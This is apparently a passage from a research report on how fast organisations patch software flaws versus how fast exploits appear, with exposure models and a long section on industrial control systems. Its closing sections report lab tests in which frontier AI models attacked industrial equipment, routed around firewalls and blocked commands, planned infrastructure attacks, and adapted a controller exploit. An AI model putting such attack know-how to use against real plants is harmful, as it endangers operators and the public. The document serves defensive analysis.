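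A simple model shows how much longer it can take to fix every machine than to fix a typical one. Suppose 20 machines in an organisation have a flaw, and each unfixed machine has an even chance of getting the fix in every nine-day period. A typical machine is then fixed in nine days. The probability that a given machine is still unfixed after *t* days is 2^(−*t*/9), and the probability that all 20 are fixed is (1 − 2^(−*t*/9))^20. This second probability reaches one half after about 44 days. With 100 machines, it takes about 65 days.

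Real organisations take longer to fix their last machines than this model predicts. The average organisation in Qualys's data had about 400 machines open to Follina, a 2022 flaw that let a Word document run an attacker's program. More than half had the fix within 23 days, but about 90 were still open on day 55, and 15 after a year.

Both medians also leave out unfinished fixes. Qualys's nine-day median covers only instances that owners closed. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in Verizon's data, so the 43-day median can only describe that minority. The survival curve is a better guide than either median to how long a machine will probably stay vulnerable.

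### Whether patching has a "speed of light"

Verizon's report suggested that the data might be a first measurement of a "speed of light" for patching, a limit that no organisation can exceed. It said that even the best organisations fix only 30–40% of KEV instances in the first week after detecting them. Its lead author, Alex Pinto, was more definite when he presented the report. According to IT Brew's *By the numbers*, he said, "We have reached the speed of light," and advised organisations to limit what attackers can reach, for example by dividing up their networks.

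In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), Saeed Abbasi, who heads threat research at Qualys, argues that owners worked as fast as ever in 2025 but that the number of instances outgrew their capacity. Abbasi also argues that no gradual increase in staff or tools can close the gap, and recommends the kind of automated system that Qualys sells.

Verizon's figures offer some support for a capacity limit, meaning that a team can fix only a handful of urgent flaws across all its machines each year. The median organisation had 11 KEV flaws in the earlier year and 16 in 2025. At the average completion rates of 38% and 26%, it would have fully fixed about four in each year. This calculation is crude because it multiplies a median by a share taken across all organisations, and two years are too few to establish a pattern.

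Qualys's own numbers fit less well with the theory that organisations can close only a fixed number of instances, because closures rose from 61 million to 480 million a year as the workload grew nearly eightfold. Some of that growth came from Qualys covering more organisations, but the number of instances is also a poor measure of work. Sending one fix to 10,000 laptops through a management system takes little more effort than sending it to 1,000, while fixing ten different servers may take ten tests, ten approvals and ten nights. The number of separate flaws and systems probably strains a team more than the number of instances.

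The share of flaws still open seven days after detection stayed between 58% and 64% in all four years, even as the workload grew. This looks more like a delay built into the process than a shortage of capacity. For example, an organisation that installs fixes every four weeks would fix only about a quarter of new flaws within seven days of finding them, even if it had few flaws and every installation went well. A shorter cycle would raise that share.

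Slower installation may not explain all of the decline in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025 the share open a week after listing rose by eight points, but the share open a week after detection rose by only two. One reason is that owners had fixed 12.1% of instances before CISA listed the flaw, down from 16.6% a year earlier. Qualys credits these early fixes to organisations that use good intelligence, and says they could not keep up with the volume. Its records cannot show why owners installed a fix, however, and routine monthly updates must account for some of the early ones. If CISA listed flaws sooner after their fixes came out in 2025 than in 2024, owners would have fixed fewer machines by the listing date even if they installed fixes at the same pace.

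The little independent research available also suggests that the limit depends on how fixes reach machines. A 2015 study by Antonio Nappa and colleagues tracked fixes for 1,593 flaws in ten common programs across 8.4 million computers. Fixes reached users significantly faster when programs updated automatically. When exploits came out, the median share of vulnerable machines with the fix was at most 14%.

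Two other studies are harder to compare with Qualys's. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), a paper on predicting which flaws attackers will use, cites data from almost 300 companies that took a median of 100 days to fix flaws and fixed three quarters of them within 392 days. The data covers flaws of all kinds, so it does not show that patching has become faster since. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026), a study of the flaws with the highest severity ratings, reports a median of 1,668 days, more than four and a half years. This figure is so far from the other results that it probably measures something different. Like the other studies, the paper found that announcing flaws faster has not led owners to fix them faster. It also found shorter delays in regulated sectors such as healthcare and telecoms.

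An organisation with limited capacity can also choose better which flaws to fix. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, expects the number of published flaws to keep rising. But only about 7% of those in 2026 were in the KEV catalog or had more than a 10% predicted chance of exploitation, so the number that need urgent attention has stayed nearly flat. In *Security Stagflation*, Sean Atkinson, the security chief at the non-profit Center for Internet Security, largely accepts this and concludes that organisations are not good enough at telling which flaws matter to them. His argument is weaker for the flaws in Verizon's data than for flaws in general, because Verizon's had already passed such a filter and still rose from 11 to 16 per organisation.

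Tod Beardsley, who ran a vulnerability response section at CISA before joining the security company runZero, draws a similar conclusion from the Verizon data. Writing for runZero (2026), he argues that KEV flaws are not equally urgent and that owners should choose which to fix based on how risky the flaw is, where the machine sits and how easily an attacker can reach it. That requires an accurate inventory, which Equifax lacked.

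Qualys compared the date of the first known attack on each of 52 well-documented KEV flaws with the average time organisations took to install the fix, and found the attackers faster in 88% of cases. But attackers had used half of these flaws before disclosure, so faster patching would not have changed the result in those cases. The first attack also hits only one or a few victims, so most organisations have longer to patch than its date suggests. The comparison is more informative for flaws where organisations had ample warning. For example, attackers first used the WebLogic flaw 71 days after disclosure, and the average organisation took 242 days to fix it.

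All these figures come from organisations that pay for software to find their flaws, or that share data with a company that does. Smaller and poorer ones are mostly missing. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks of release. Trailing-edge organisations probably take longer to install a fix than any of these medians, and many have no one whose job is to measure how long they take.

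## A model of exploit speed against patching speed

The harm from an early exploit depends on how many machines still lack the fix when it appears. Exposure, counted in machine-days, is the number of unfixed machines on each day, added up over all the days when attackers have a working exploit. Ten machines that stay unfixed for 30 days after the exploit appears add up to 300 machine-days, as does one machine that stays unfixed for 300 days.

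The survival curve gives the number of open machines. Let *S*(*t*) be the share still unfixed *t* days after the fix came out, *T* the day on which attackers first have an exploit, *H* the last day counted and *n* the number of machines. Then:

exposure = *n* × ∫ *S*(*t*) d*t*, taken from *T* to *H*

This is the area under the survival curve to the right of the exploit date, times the number of machines. If attackers have the same small chance *h* of compromising any open machine on any day, then:

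expected compromises = *h* × exposure

AI could make *T* earlier, raise *h* by making it practical to attack more targets, or lower *S* by speeding up installation. For the many flaws that attackers never use, *T* never comes and the exposure is zero.

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. An organisation has 100 machines with the same flaw, and the survival curve over one year is:

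*S*(*t*) = 0.91·e^(−*t*/22.35) + 0.09

The first term describes the 91 of every 100 machines that eventually get the fix, half of them within about 15 days. The second term describes the tail, the nine machines that stay unpatched all year. The curve leaves 35% of machines open on day 28 and 9% after a year, matching Qualys's 2025 data. The table compares an exploit on day 59, the time between Microsoft's patch and WannaCry, with one on day 1, which is possible with AI models that can produce exploits within hours.

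| Machine-days of exposure in one year | Exploit on day 59 | Exploit on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 machines that get the fix | 145 | 1,945 |
| 9 machines that never do | 2,754 | 3,276 |
| All 100 machines | 2,899 | 5,221 |

The faster exploit raises the exposure of machines that get the fix about 13-fold, and that of machines that never get it by only 19%. A machine fixed on day 20 used to be safe from this exploit and is now exposed for 19 days. A machine that never gets the fix was exposed for 306 days and is now exposed for 364. It gains more days of exposure than the others, but it was already exposed for most of the year.

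Earlier exploits can add at most about a fifth to the tail's exposure, but a tenfold rise in *h* would raise the tail's expected compromises tenfold. AI would therefore harm the tail mainly by making attacks so cheap that attackers go after organisations they used to ignore.

The same sums show what two improvements in defence would be worth.

| Machine-days of exposure in one year | Exploit on day 59 | Exploit on day 1 |
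|---|---|---|
| Patching as above | 2,900 | 5,200 |
| Patching time halved | 2,760 | 4,200 |
| Tail halved | 1,530 | 3,700 |
| Both | 1,380 | 2,600 |

Halving the patching time saves about 140 machine-days of exposure with the slow exploit and about 1,000 with the fast one, about seven times as much. With the fast exploit, halving the tail still saves more, about 1,500. Doing both brings exposure slightly below its level with the slow exploit and neither improvement. These figures exclude cost, and replacing four or five old machines may be far more expensive than patching the other 91 a week sooner.

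The curve also underestimates how many machines remain unpatched in the middle of the period. It leaves 11% open on day 91, when Qualys measured 21%. Joining Qualys's measured points with straight lines gives roughly 4,400 machine-days for the slow exploit and 6,900 for the fast one. Total exposure is higher than under the curve, but the faster exploit raises it by 58% instead of 80%, because many real machines are patched only after two to six months and were already exposed to slow exploits.

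### Writing fixes faster or installing them faster

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, examined the same race for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They separated three delays (writing the fix, installing it and writing the exploit) and fitted a curve to earlier data for each. The formulas are in a technical companion that Lohn and Jackson published under nearly the same title:

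- The share of machines that have installed an available fix after *t* days is 1 − e^(−*t*/144), which reaches one half at about day 100.
- The share of flaws with an exploit after *t* days is 0.135·*t*^0.349·e^(−0.00079*t*), which reaches one half at about day 50.
- Makers have a fix ready for about 80% of flaws on the day of disclosure. For the rest, they are likeliest to finish one soon after disclosure and become steadily less likely to do so later.

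Lohn and Jackson focused on the flaws without a ready fix. They multiplied the share of machines still unfixed by the share of flaws with an exploit to get the share of machines that attackers can exploit. That share peaks at 41% on day 55 and is still 8.5% after a year.

The model was then rerun with one delay changed at a time. If makers wrote every fix instantly, the peak would fall by about 13%. If owners installed fixes five times as fast, it would fall by about 25%. The drop on day 100 would be much larger, from about 37% of machines to about 10% according to the formulas. The main report gives this drop as 400%, which is impossible. Instant exploits would leave 60% more machines exposed on day 100 than in the original case.

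In the model, if AI writes both exploits and fixes instantly, 30% more machines are exposed on day 100 than if it writes neither. This helps attackers because owners still have to install the fixes. The increase is 60% for the 80% of flaws that already have a fix at disclosure, because writing fixes faster makes no difference for them.

In Lohn and Jackson's installation curve, every machine is eventually patched. The curve leaves 8% of machines unpatched after one year, close to the measured figure, but under 1% after two, so legacy systems would all but disappear within a few years. Qualys's curve, however, had almost stopped falling by the end of the first year. The model is therefore a reasonable guide to the machines that owners do patch, but it has little bearing on those they never patch. For the machines that do get patched, it supports putting money into installing fixes before writing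 them faster.

### More effort on both sides

Someone has to find a flaw before the race to patch it can begin, and AI speeds up finding too. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled this earlier stage. A system contains *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds *D*. The attacker gains a zero-day whenever it finds a flaw that the defender has missed, so until one side has found everything:

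expected zero-days = *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

Suppose there are ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them at random with equal effort. If each finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days, meaning flaws the defender has missed. The expected number rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 0.9 if each finds nine and to zero if each finds all ten. Extra effort by both sides helps the attacker at first, because two small random samples rarely overlap. It later helps the defender, who by then has found most of the flaws. If both sides use similar AI tools and so tend to find the same flaws, the attacker can expect fewer zero-days than these figures.

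Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that no new flaws appear while the two sides are searching, so the supply can run out. Lohn and Jackson give a reason to doubt that it will. They model the rate of discovery as falling over time in proportion to *t*^(−α), where α measures how quickly a searcher runs out of ideas. For simple automated testing, α was between 2 and 4, and discovery soon dried up. For groups of people competing for rewards, α was about 0.4, and when α is below 1 the total number of finds grows without limit. Lohn and Jackson conclude that tools that only search faster help defenders, who can exhaust the supply before release, while tools that search as inventively as people could do more harm than good by turning up new flaws for years.

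Murphy and Stone object that such models presume a defender who takes the risk seriously and can raise its investment in time. Most trailing-edge organisations do neither. The formula also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it, which is true only of machines that get the fix. On a machine that never does, the defender's discoveries can make matters worse, because every published fix may reveal a flaw that the attacker had missed. If attackers can turn every fix into an exploit, they can use any flaw that either side has found:

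usable flaws = *A* + *D* − *A* × *D*/*N*

When each side finds five of the ten flaws, an up-to-date machine is open to 2.5 of them on average and a never-patched machine to 7.5. When each finds nine, the figures are 0.9 and 9.9. More searching by both sides eventually makes maintained systems safe, but it leaves the legacy machine open to nearly every flaw.

### When publishing a fix helps

If published fixes can hurt some owners, it matters how the harm compares with the benefit. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes what each depends on. The paper is mainly about whether AI researchers should publish work that others could misuse, and it uses software flaws as a comparison. Publication adds little to attackers' abilities if they would have found the information anyway or cannot use it. Publication helps defenders if an effective remedy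 exists and can reach the people who need it at low cost.

Shevlane and Dafoe think software flaws usually meet these conditions, since makers can often write a complete fix within weeks and send it out over the internet. Their counterexample is a weakness in door locks from 2003, when a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the master-key system in each building. A controller in a water plant or a scanner that only its manufacturer may update has more in common with those locks than with a web browser. The case for publishing software fixes is therefore strongest where makers can push them out automatically.

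The exposure formula shows how much publication can raise the attack rate before it does more harm than good. Suppose that without publication a few attackers know of the flaw and can attack all 100 machines throughout the year, for a total exposure of 36,400 machine-days counted from day 1. Publishing the fix cuts exposure to about 5,200 machine-days even if an exploit follows within a day, but it brings in more attackers. Publication reduces expected compromises as long as it raises the attack rate less than sevenfold. For the 91 machines that get the fix, the limit is 17-fold. The other nine stay unpatched, so any rise in the attack rate leaves them worse off.

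Shevlane and Dafoe add that publication matters most to attackers of middling skill, who can use a finding but could not have discovered it themselves. An AI model that turns fixes into exploits extends that range to much less skilled people, so it probably raises the attack rate after each publication. Makers can hardly respond by withholding fixes, since the same models can find the flaws anyway.

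### The limiting step can move

Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) model finding, patching and attacking together in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*. New flaws arise in a system at rate γ, and the defender finds each one at rate δ. Found flaws join a queue that the patching team works through at rate μ. Because new flaws keep arriving, the team's effective speed is μ − γ. Each attacker working on a flaw draws in others at rate λ, exploits the flaw at rate θ and then leaves, so the number of attackers grows at rate λ − θ.

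The expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if both δ and μ − γ are greater than the attackers' growth rate. Speeding up the faster of the two defensive steps does not help if the slower one does not exceed that rate. A defender dividing a fixed budget between the two steps does best when δ equals μ − γ. Cosandal and colleagues then consider an AI that doubles the rates on both sides.

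| Rate | Before AI | After AI doubles both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in attackers (λ − θ) | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Finding flaws (δ) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Effective patching (μ − γ) | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Expected exploits per flaw | 34 | Unlimited |

Before AI, patching is the slower defensive step, but it still outpaces the attackers. Doubling μ from 1 to 2 makes effective patching six times as fast, because new flaws still arrive at 0.8 and the spare patching capacity rises from 0.2 to 1.2. Finding flaws only doubles in speed, so it becomes the slower step, and the attackers outpace it. For an owner who waits for published fixes, the matching step is learning which machines have the flaw, which Equifax failed to do.

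The example's result depends on which rates AI leaves unchanged. Cosandal and colleagues hold θ, the rate at which attackers finish and leave, fixed while attackers recruit one another twice as fast, so the attackers' growth rate nearly quadruples. If AI also doubled θ, growth would be 0.30, below both defensive rates, and their formula would give about 7 expected exploits, down from the original 34. If new flaws also arrived twice as fast, every rate would have doubled and the expected number would be 34 again. The example shows that equal improvements for attackers and defenders can change security, but it doesn't show which side would gain.

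The "unlimited" result also arises partly because the model has no limit on the number of attackers. In a second version, where attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw, the expected number of exploits stays finite.

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, expect the bottleneck to move the opposite way, from finding flaws to fixing them. AI makes it easy to report possible flaws, but people still have to check the reports, review the fixes and release them. The two papers can both be right about different organisations. A software maker with strong AI tools may have more confirmed flaws than it can fix, while a hospital may have a list of published fixes but no reliable list of its machines.

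### Where the assumptions fail

The worked example assumes that every open machine faces the same risk every day. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) argues that attacks on a flaw usually decline with its age, as attackers move to newer targets. If the attack rate in the worked example halved every 90 days after the exploit appeared, the machines that eventually get the fix would account for 60% of expected compromises with the fast exploit, up from 37%. Faster exploits would then matter more, and machines that never get the fix would matter less. But attackers return to old flaws, as VulnCheck's counts show, and if exploits become easier to write, more of those flaws could be worth revisiting.

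Multiplying the attack rate by exposure also counts repeated attacks on the same machine, which makes little difference when attacks are rare. At 1% a day, the formula gives 52 compromises with the fast exploit, but only about 25 different machines would be hit, including nearly all of the nine in the tail. At higher attack rates, most of the additional machines hit are ones that would have received the fix later.

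The assumption that machines are compromised independently is harder to defend. At an attack rate of one in 10,000 per machine-day, the expected number of compromises is 0.29 with the slow exploit and 0.52 with the fast one, and the chance of at least one is 25% with the slow exploit and 41% with the fast one. If every machine can reach every other and the first compromise spreads to all of them, the expected loss is about 25 machines with the slow exploit and 41 with the fast one.

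*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models this kind of spread in a simulated network of 260 connected systems. Unfixed flaws make each system easier to compromise from its neighbours, so a patching backlog raises the risk to the whole network. The abstract suggests that segmentation, which weakens the links between systems, can limit the spread better than faster repair alone, but the results table for the network with a few highly connected hubs shows the reverse. Doubling repair capacity brought the final risk score to 0.657, while cutting link strength by 60% left it at 0.828. Doing both gave 0.623. Faghani chose the parameters rather than measuring them, so the ranking could differ in a real network.

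Real patching is also less regular than the queue that Cosandal and colleagues assume. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal, 2026) describes flaws that arrive in bursts and repair times with a heavy tail, so extremely long delays are much more common than in the simple model. If the tail is heavy enough, the expected number of exploits is infinite when attackers multiply at any steady rate, however slow. The model then has no threshold between safe and unsafe, so it cannot be used to calculate how much faster an owner of legacy systems would have to patch.

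Counting machine-days gives a spare laptop the same weight as a controller in a power station. If each of the nine machines in the tail matters as much as ten of the others, the tail accounts for 94% of the expected loss with the fast exploit. With this weighting, moving the exploit from day 59 to day 1 raises the expected loss by 25% instead of 80%.

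## Industrial control systems

Owners of operational technology often cannot install a fix when they want to, because it usually has to pass through several companies before it reaches them, and installing it may require stopping machinery. Attackers can also misuse many industrial devices without exploiting a software flaw, and patches cannot prevent this.

### Controllers, operator stations and protocols

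A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small, rugged computer wired to sensors, valves, pumps and motors. It runs one program in a loop, reading the sensors, working out what to do and setting the outputs many times a second. In a waterworks, for example, a controller might start a pump when the level in a tank falls below a target value, known as a setpoint. Staff watch the process and change setpoints from operator stations, usually ordinary computers running supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software. Engineers write the controllers' programs on separate engineering workstations.

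These machines communicate through industrial protocols. A typical message is a command to read or write the value at an address in a controller's memory. Engineers designed many of the protocols for closed networks, where they presumed every device belonged to the plant. A controller that follows such a protocol carries out a command without checking who sent it.

Electrical substations have protective relays, which open a circuit breaker when they detect a fault on a line. *An advanced cyber physical system security testbed for substation automation* explains that IEC 61850, the international standard for substation automation, defines three main protocols. MMS carries readings and commands between operator stations and devices. GOOSE carries urgent messages between the devices themselves, such as an order to open a breaker. Sampled Values carries streams of current and voltage measurements.

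### Service life and planned shutdowns

Industrial components often last 10 to 15 years, and sometimes longer, while office computers last three to five years, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* by Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, published by the US standards institute NIST.

An engineer usually has to stop a controller's program to load new firmware, the software built into the device. The pumps and valves it runs then go to a preset state, which may mean off. Some plants have paired controllers, so one can run the process while engineers update the other. Other plants have to stop the process, and those that run around the clock may do so only once a year or less. In a substation, a relay can't protect its line while it is out of service, so the utility has to rely on a backup relay or switch the line off.

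Restarting is also slow. For *The SANS 2025 State of ICS Security Report*, Christopher (2025) surveyed more than 330 industrial security professionals on behalf of the SANS Institute, a training company. They had contained 55% of incidents within 48 hours, but nearly one in five took more than a month to fix. Christopher attributes the difference largely to the physical process, because staff have to check the state of each device and agree with safety engineers that the process can run before they restart it. These figures describe recovery from attacks, but a failed update can require some of the same checks.

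### libIEC61850: from the library to the substation

libIEC61850 is an open-source library that equipment makers build into substation products so that they can communicate using MMS and GOOSE. The German company MZ Automation maintains it. In spring 2026 Abhinav Agarwal, a software engineer, used AI to review the code, which was unfamiliar to him, and found four flaws within a week. The AI findings went through a process called refute-or-promote before a person reviewed them. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes the method: models from different makers receive instructions to attack each reported flaw, and only reports that survive go forward.

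The dates below come from the disclosure that Agarwal (2026) published as *libIEC61850*.

| Date in 2026 | Days after the fix | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | −1 | Agarwal reports the four flaws to MZ Automation |
| 8 May | 0 | MZ Automation puts all four fixes in its public development code |
| 9 June | 32 | CISA reserves CVE numbers |
| 3 July | 56 | Agarwal tells CISA and MZ Automation that exploit code will follow the advisory |
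| 23 July | 76 | MZ Automation releases version 1.6.2, CISA publishes its advisory, and Agarwal publishes the exploit code |

The four flaws affect every version from 1.0.0 to 1.6.1, and each can crash the software. In the default configurations that Agarwal tested, an attacker who could reach the device needed no password. The most serious flaw also let Agarwal run commands, but only on a laboratory build with standard memory protections turned off. MITRE's *Stack-based Buffer Overflow in MZ Automation libIEC61850* (2026), the official record of that flaw, lists no known exploitation.

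For 76 days anyone could read the fixes, but users of the library had no notice that the changes closed security holes. The median delay in PoCEvolve's collection was 18 days. Attackers have probably exploited such a delay before. In *AI Sped Discovery, Not Delivery*, Agarwal cites Mandiant's assessment of a flaw in Ivanti's remote-access equipment. Ivanti shipped the fix in February 2025 in a release that looked routine. Mandiant thinks a group linked to China likely studied that release. The group was attacking unpatched machines by mid-March, weeks before Ivanti's advisory.

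Utilities buy relays, gateways and controllers that contain libIEC61850, and they generally cannot rebuild the firmware. The availability of version 1.6.2 on 23 July therefore did not by itself make any substation safer. Each manufacturer first had to establish which of its products contained an affected version. The official record names only the library, so owners could not use it to check whether a particular relay was vulnerable.

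The maker then had to build new firmware, either by moving to version 1.6.2 or by copying the fixes into the older version it already used (backporting). Moving takes a lot of work for a product built on version 1.5 or earlier. In the release notes for *1.6.0*, mzillgith, a developer of the library, warned that version 1.6 represents a device's data in a way incompatible with earlier versions, so product makers have to regenerate part of their code. Backporting involves less change, but it can leave other flaws open. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-63550* describes another flaw in the same library, published a week after the first four and also fixed in 1.6.2. A maker that had copied only Agarwal's four fixes would probably have had to build new firmware again.

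The maker then tests that the new firmware still conforms to IEC 61850, since a relay has to understand messages from other companies' equipment, and that its protective functions still work. Next, the utility tests the firmware on its own configuration. In a July 2026 advisory about grid controllers, Siemens strongly recommends that customers validate every security update before applying it and that trained staff supervise the installation. Siemens allows automated installation on many devices at once where the product supports it. Otherwise, an engineer may have to travel to each site during a maintenance window, install the firmware and confirm that the relay has kept its settings.

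Suppose a utility takes its lines out of service for maintenance in the first week of May each year. If the product maker and the utility need three months after 23 July to build and test the firmware, it is ready in late October and reaches the relays in May 2027, a year after the fix became public. If AI cuts the three months to one, the relays still get it in May 2027. But if the work takes ten months, the firmware is ready in late May, after that year's maintenance, and the relays stay vulnerable until May 2028. Finishing a month sooner would then save a year. Faster coding and testing therefore help only when they get the firmware ready for a maintenance period it would otherwise have missed.

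Some relays have no fix to install. CISA's *Hitachi Energy Relion 670, 650 Series and SAM600-IO Product*, a notice from June 2025, covers two flaws in VxWorks, an operating system for embedded devices. The flaws have CVE numbers from 2020. Hitachi Energy offered corrected firmware for five recent version lines of its Relion relays but only workarounds for older versions. The gap between 2020 and 2025 may overstate the delay, because CISA was republishing Hitachi Energy's own notice, which customers may have had earlier. Owners with one of the oldest versions can get a fix only if their relay can move to newer firmware.

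Agarwal concludes that AI shortened every step up to the fix and none after it. The evidence is two cases that Agarwal chose and took part in, this one and one involving a library for medical images. The conclusion does fit the general pattern in patching data, where writing the fix is rarely the slowest step. Agarwal also published exploit code on the day of the advisory, so makers of substation products had to start their work with the exploit already public, although the code mostly demonstrated crashes.

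### Weaknesses that no patch removes

The four flaws in libIEC61850 are programming mistakes, and correcting them makes the library behave as its programmers intended. Many industrial protocols, however, lack authentication by design, so a device that accepts commands from an unknown sender is working as intended. A patch cannot fix this without changing how the device communicates, which may leave it unable to exchange data with the equipment around it.

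In *Detection and Prevention of Process Disruption Attacks in the Electrical Power Systems* (2026), researchers attacked a smart substation with scripts that sent MMS messages to change the status of its circuit breakers. Some of the scripts used libIEC61850 itself. A fully patched copy of the library can send the same messages, so installing version 1.6.2 everywhere would not have prevented the attack. The researchers defended against it by inspecting MMS traffic and blocking the harmful commands.

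Attackers were using the same approach against Siemens controllers in 2026. Help Net Security's *US agencies warn of AI-powered attacks on Siemens industrial controllers* (2026) reports a joint warning by the NSA, CISA, the FBI and two other US agencies. Attackers searched the internet for controllers in Siemens' S7 series and got in with default or weak passwords. They then used AI to help write scripts, based on a freely available programming library, that could read and change the controllers' memory and programs through the normal S7 protocol. The agencies advised owners to install security patches, take controllers off the internet and tighten access. The last two measures address this method.

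Authentication is available for newer equipment. libIEC61850 1.6.0 supports TLS 1.3, which encrypts and authenticates connections. It also supports role-based access control as defined in IEC 62351, the security standard that accompanies IEC 61850. But somebody has to turn these features on and manage the keys, and the devices at both ends have to support them. An old relay usually has to be replaced to do so, so the weakness can last as long as the relay does.

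### Dragos's figures for 2025

Dragos, a US company that sells operational technology (OT) security products and services, reviews each year's published flaws in industrial equipment and sorts them by urgency into "Now", "Next" and "Never". Two announcements of the same annual report, Dragos' *Launched* and a Dragos press release (2026), give its 2025 figures in slightly different forms.

| Dragos's finding for 2025 | Report announcement | Press release |
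|---|---|---|
| "Now": needs immediate action | 3% | 2% |
| "Next": can wait for maintenance or other controls | 71% | not given |
| "Never": not worth fixing | 27% | not given |
| Advisories with no patch or mitigation | 25% | 26% |
| Actively exploited | 4% | not given |
| Wrong severity score | not given | 25% |

The three urgency shares add up to 101%, presumably because of rounding. Rounding may also explain the differences between the two documents. These discrepancies don't affect the overall findings.

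Dragos has a commercial interest in some of these numbers. For example, it reports having to supply alternative mitigations for 52% of advisories, and it sells that kind of advice. Its own analysts judged how urgent the flaws were, and outsiders cannot easily check those judgements. However, a company trying to frighten customers into buying would be unlikely to report that 27% of flaws need no work. The 4% of flaws that attackers used is within the 0.9% to 6% range that other organisations have found for software in general.

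A wrong severity score matters more in a plant than in an office, because a planned shutdown leaves time for only a limited number of updates. In the libIEC61850 record, for example, the most serious flaw scores 8.1 ("high") on one version of the standard severity scale and 9.2 ("critical") on the next. Neither score accounts for whether the device can be reached from outside or what it controls. The record's title and description also name different types of memory error.

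"Next" covers a wide range of delays. Postponing a fix until the next shutdown leaves a machine open for many more days, which is tolerable if other controls make *h*, the daily chance of an attack in the previous section's model, small enough. Dragos's 71% therefore depends on those controls being in place, and its own fieldwork suggests that they often are not. Dragos found poor separation between office and plant networks in 81% of its assessments. The sites that hire Dragos may not be typical, but there is little reason to think they are much worse than sites that hire nobody.

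### The case that patching matters less

Many operational technology specialists consider an unpatched controller less worrying than an unpatched office server. To cause physical harm, an attacker must reach the controller and know what to change. Its memory may be a list of numbered addresses, with nothing to show which one holds a boiler's pressure limit. Separate safety equipment may also stop the process before anything breaks. An attacker who can overcome these obstacles can often cause harm with ordinary commands, without exploiting a software flaw, and an exploit is much less useful to an attacker who can't overcome them.

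Attacks with physical effects have been rare. Waterfall Security Solutions, another vendor, counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. The SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* identifies staff's inability to see what was happening on their own networks, more than zero-days, as the cause of most failures. In many of the most disruptive incidents, attackers never touched a controller but disabled the servers and login systems that operators depend on. The SANS piece interprets Dragos's data, so it does not independently confirm Dragos's conclusions.

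Booz Allen, a US consulting firm, built a mock factory in its lab with hundreds of devices, including real controllers and a robotic arm, and gave leading AI models eight attack goals. The models met all eight, mostly by using the devices' own protocols and default passwords, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set in its lab* (2026). One model found a SCADA gateway that was already logged in to fourteen devices, including every controller the model had identified. Patching those controllers would not have stopped an attacker who had access to the gateway.

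### The case that AI supplies the missing knowledge

If patching has mattered less because few attackers understood industrial processes, it matters more as that understanding becomes easier to acquire. Some groups were already acquiring it by hand. In 2025, Dragos observed state-aligned attackers copying configuration and alarm files and working out how commands travel through a plant, according to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026). Katell Thielemann, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told TechTarget that AI could give activists and others this understanding, since it can read publicly available technical drawings and process manuals.

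In the Booz Allen test, the models received only the network boundaries, with no engineering documents or advice on industrial equipment. One model found a protective relay repeating an unanswered request every second, identified the relay as critical to safety, and worked out how to impersonate the device it was trying to contact. In another run, a model broke in at the network's outer edge and was operating among the control devices about 16 minutes later. Help Net Security compares this with days of work by several specialists.

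Firewalls and monitoring tools slowed the models down, one controller at first rejected a stop command, and a local setting blocked a motor start in one run, but the models often found another route. They paused for human approval before any physical action, and moving a robotic arm in a laboratory is very different from damaging a chemical plant that has its own safety systems.

The security company Frenos tested AI models only on planning attacks, using models of water and power systems. Three leading commercial AI models produced workable attack plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The best open-weight model did so in 36.2%. Frenos gave the AI models information about the systems, and some plans skipped necessary steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have. The share of plans that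 would work in practice is therefore much lower than these percentages.

Exploiting flaws in controllers was still harder for AI in 2026 than issuing ordinary commands. Cybersecurity Dive's *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (2026) describes an experiment by the security company Forescout. Its researchers asked Claude to adapt their existing exploit for a controller made by the German company WAGO to a similar model with the same 2021 flaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could only crash the controller. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded, and the whole process took eight hours, with a researcher steering it away from dead ends. When Claude tried to improve the exploit, it permanently ruined the controller.

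Forescout considers such attacks less attractive for now than easier alternatives (Fadilpašić, 2026, *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*). That agrees with the Booz Allen result, where the models mostly took the easier way. But Opus 4.6 is older than the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic used in its Firefox and Windows tests, and a newer model might have needed less help. The experiment also matters for old flaws, because industrial equipment comes in many slightly different models and an exploit for one often fails on the next. Owners of uncommon models have been protected because few specialists would spend weeks adapting an exploit to them. If the work takes a day, those owners lose that protection, and a flaw in Dragos's "Next" group may need attention sooner.

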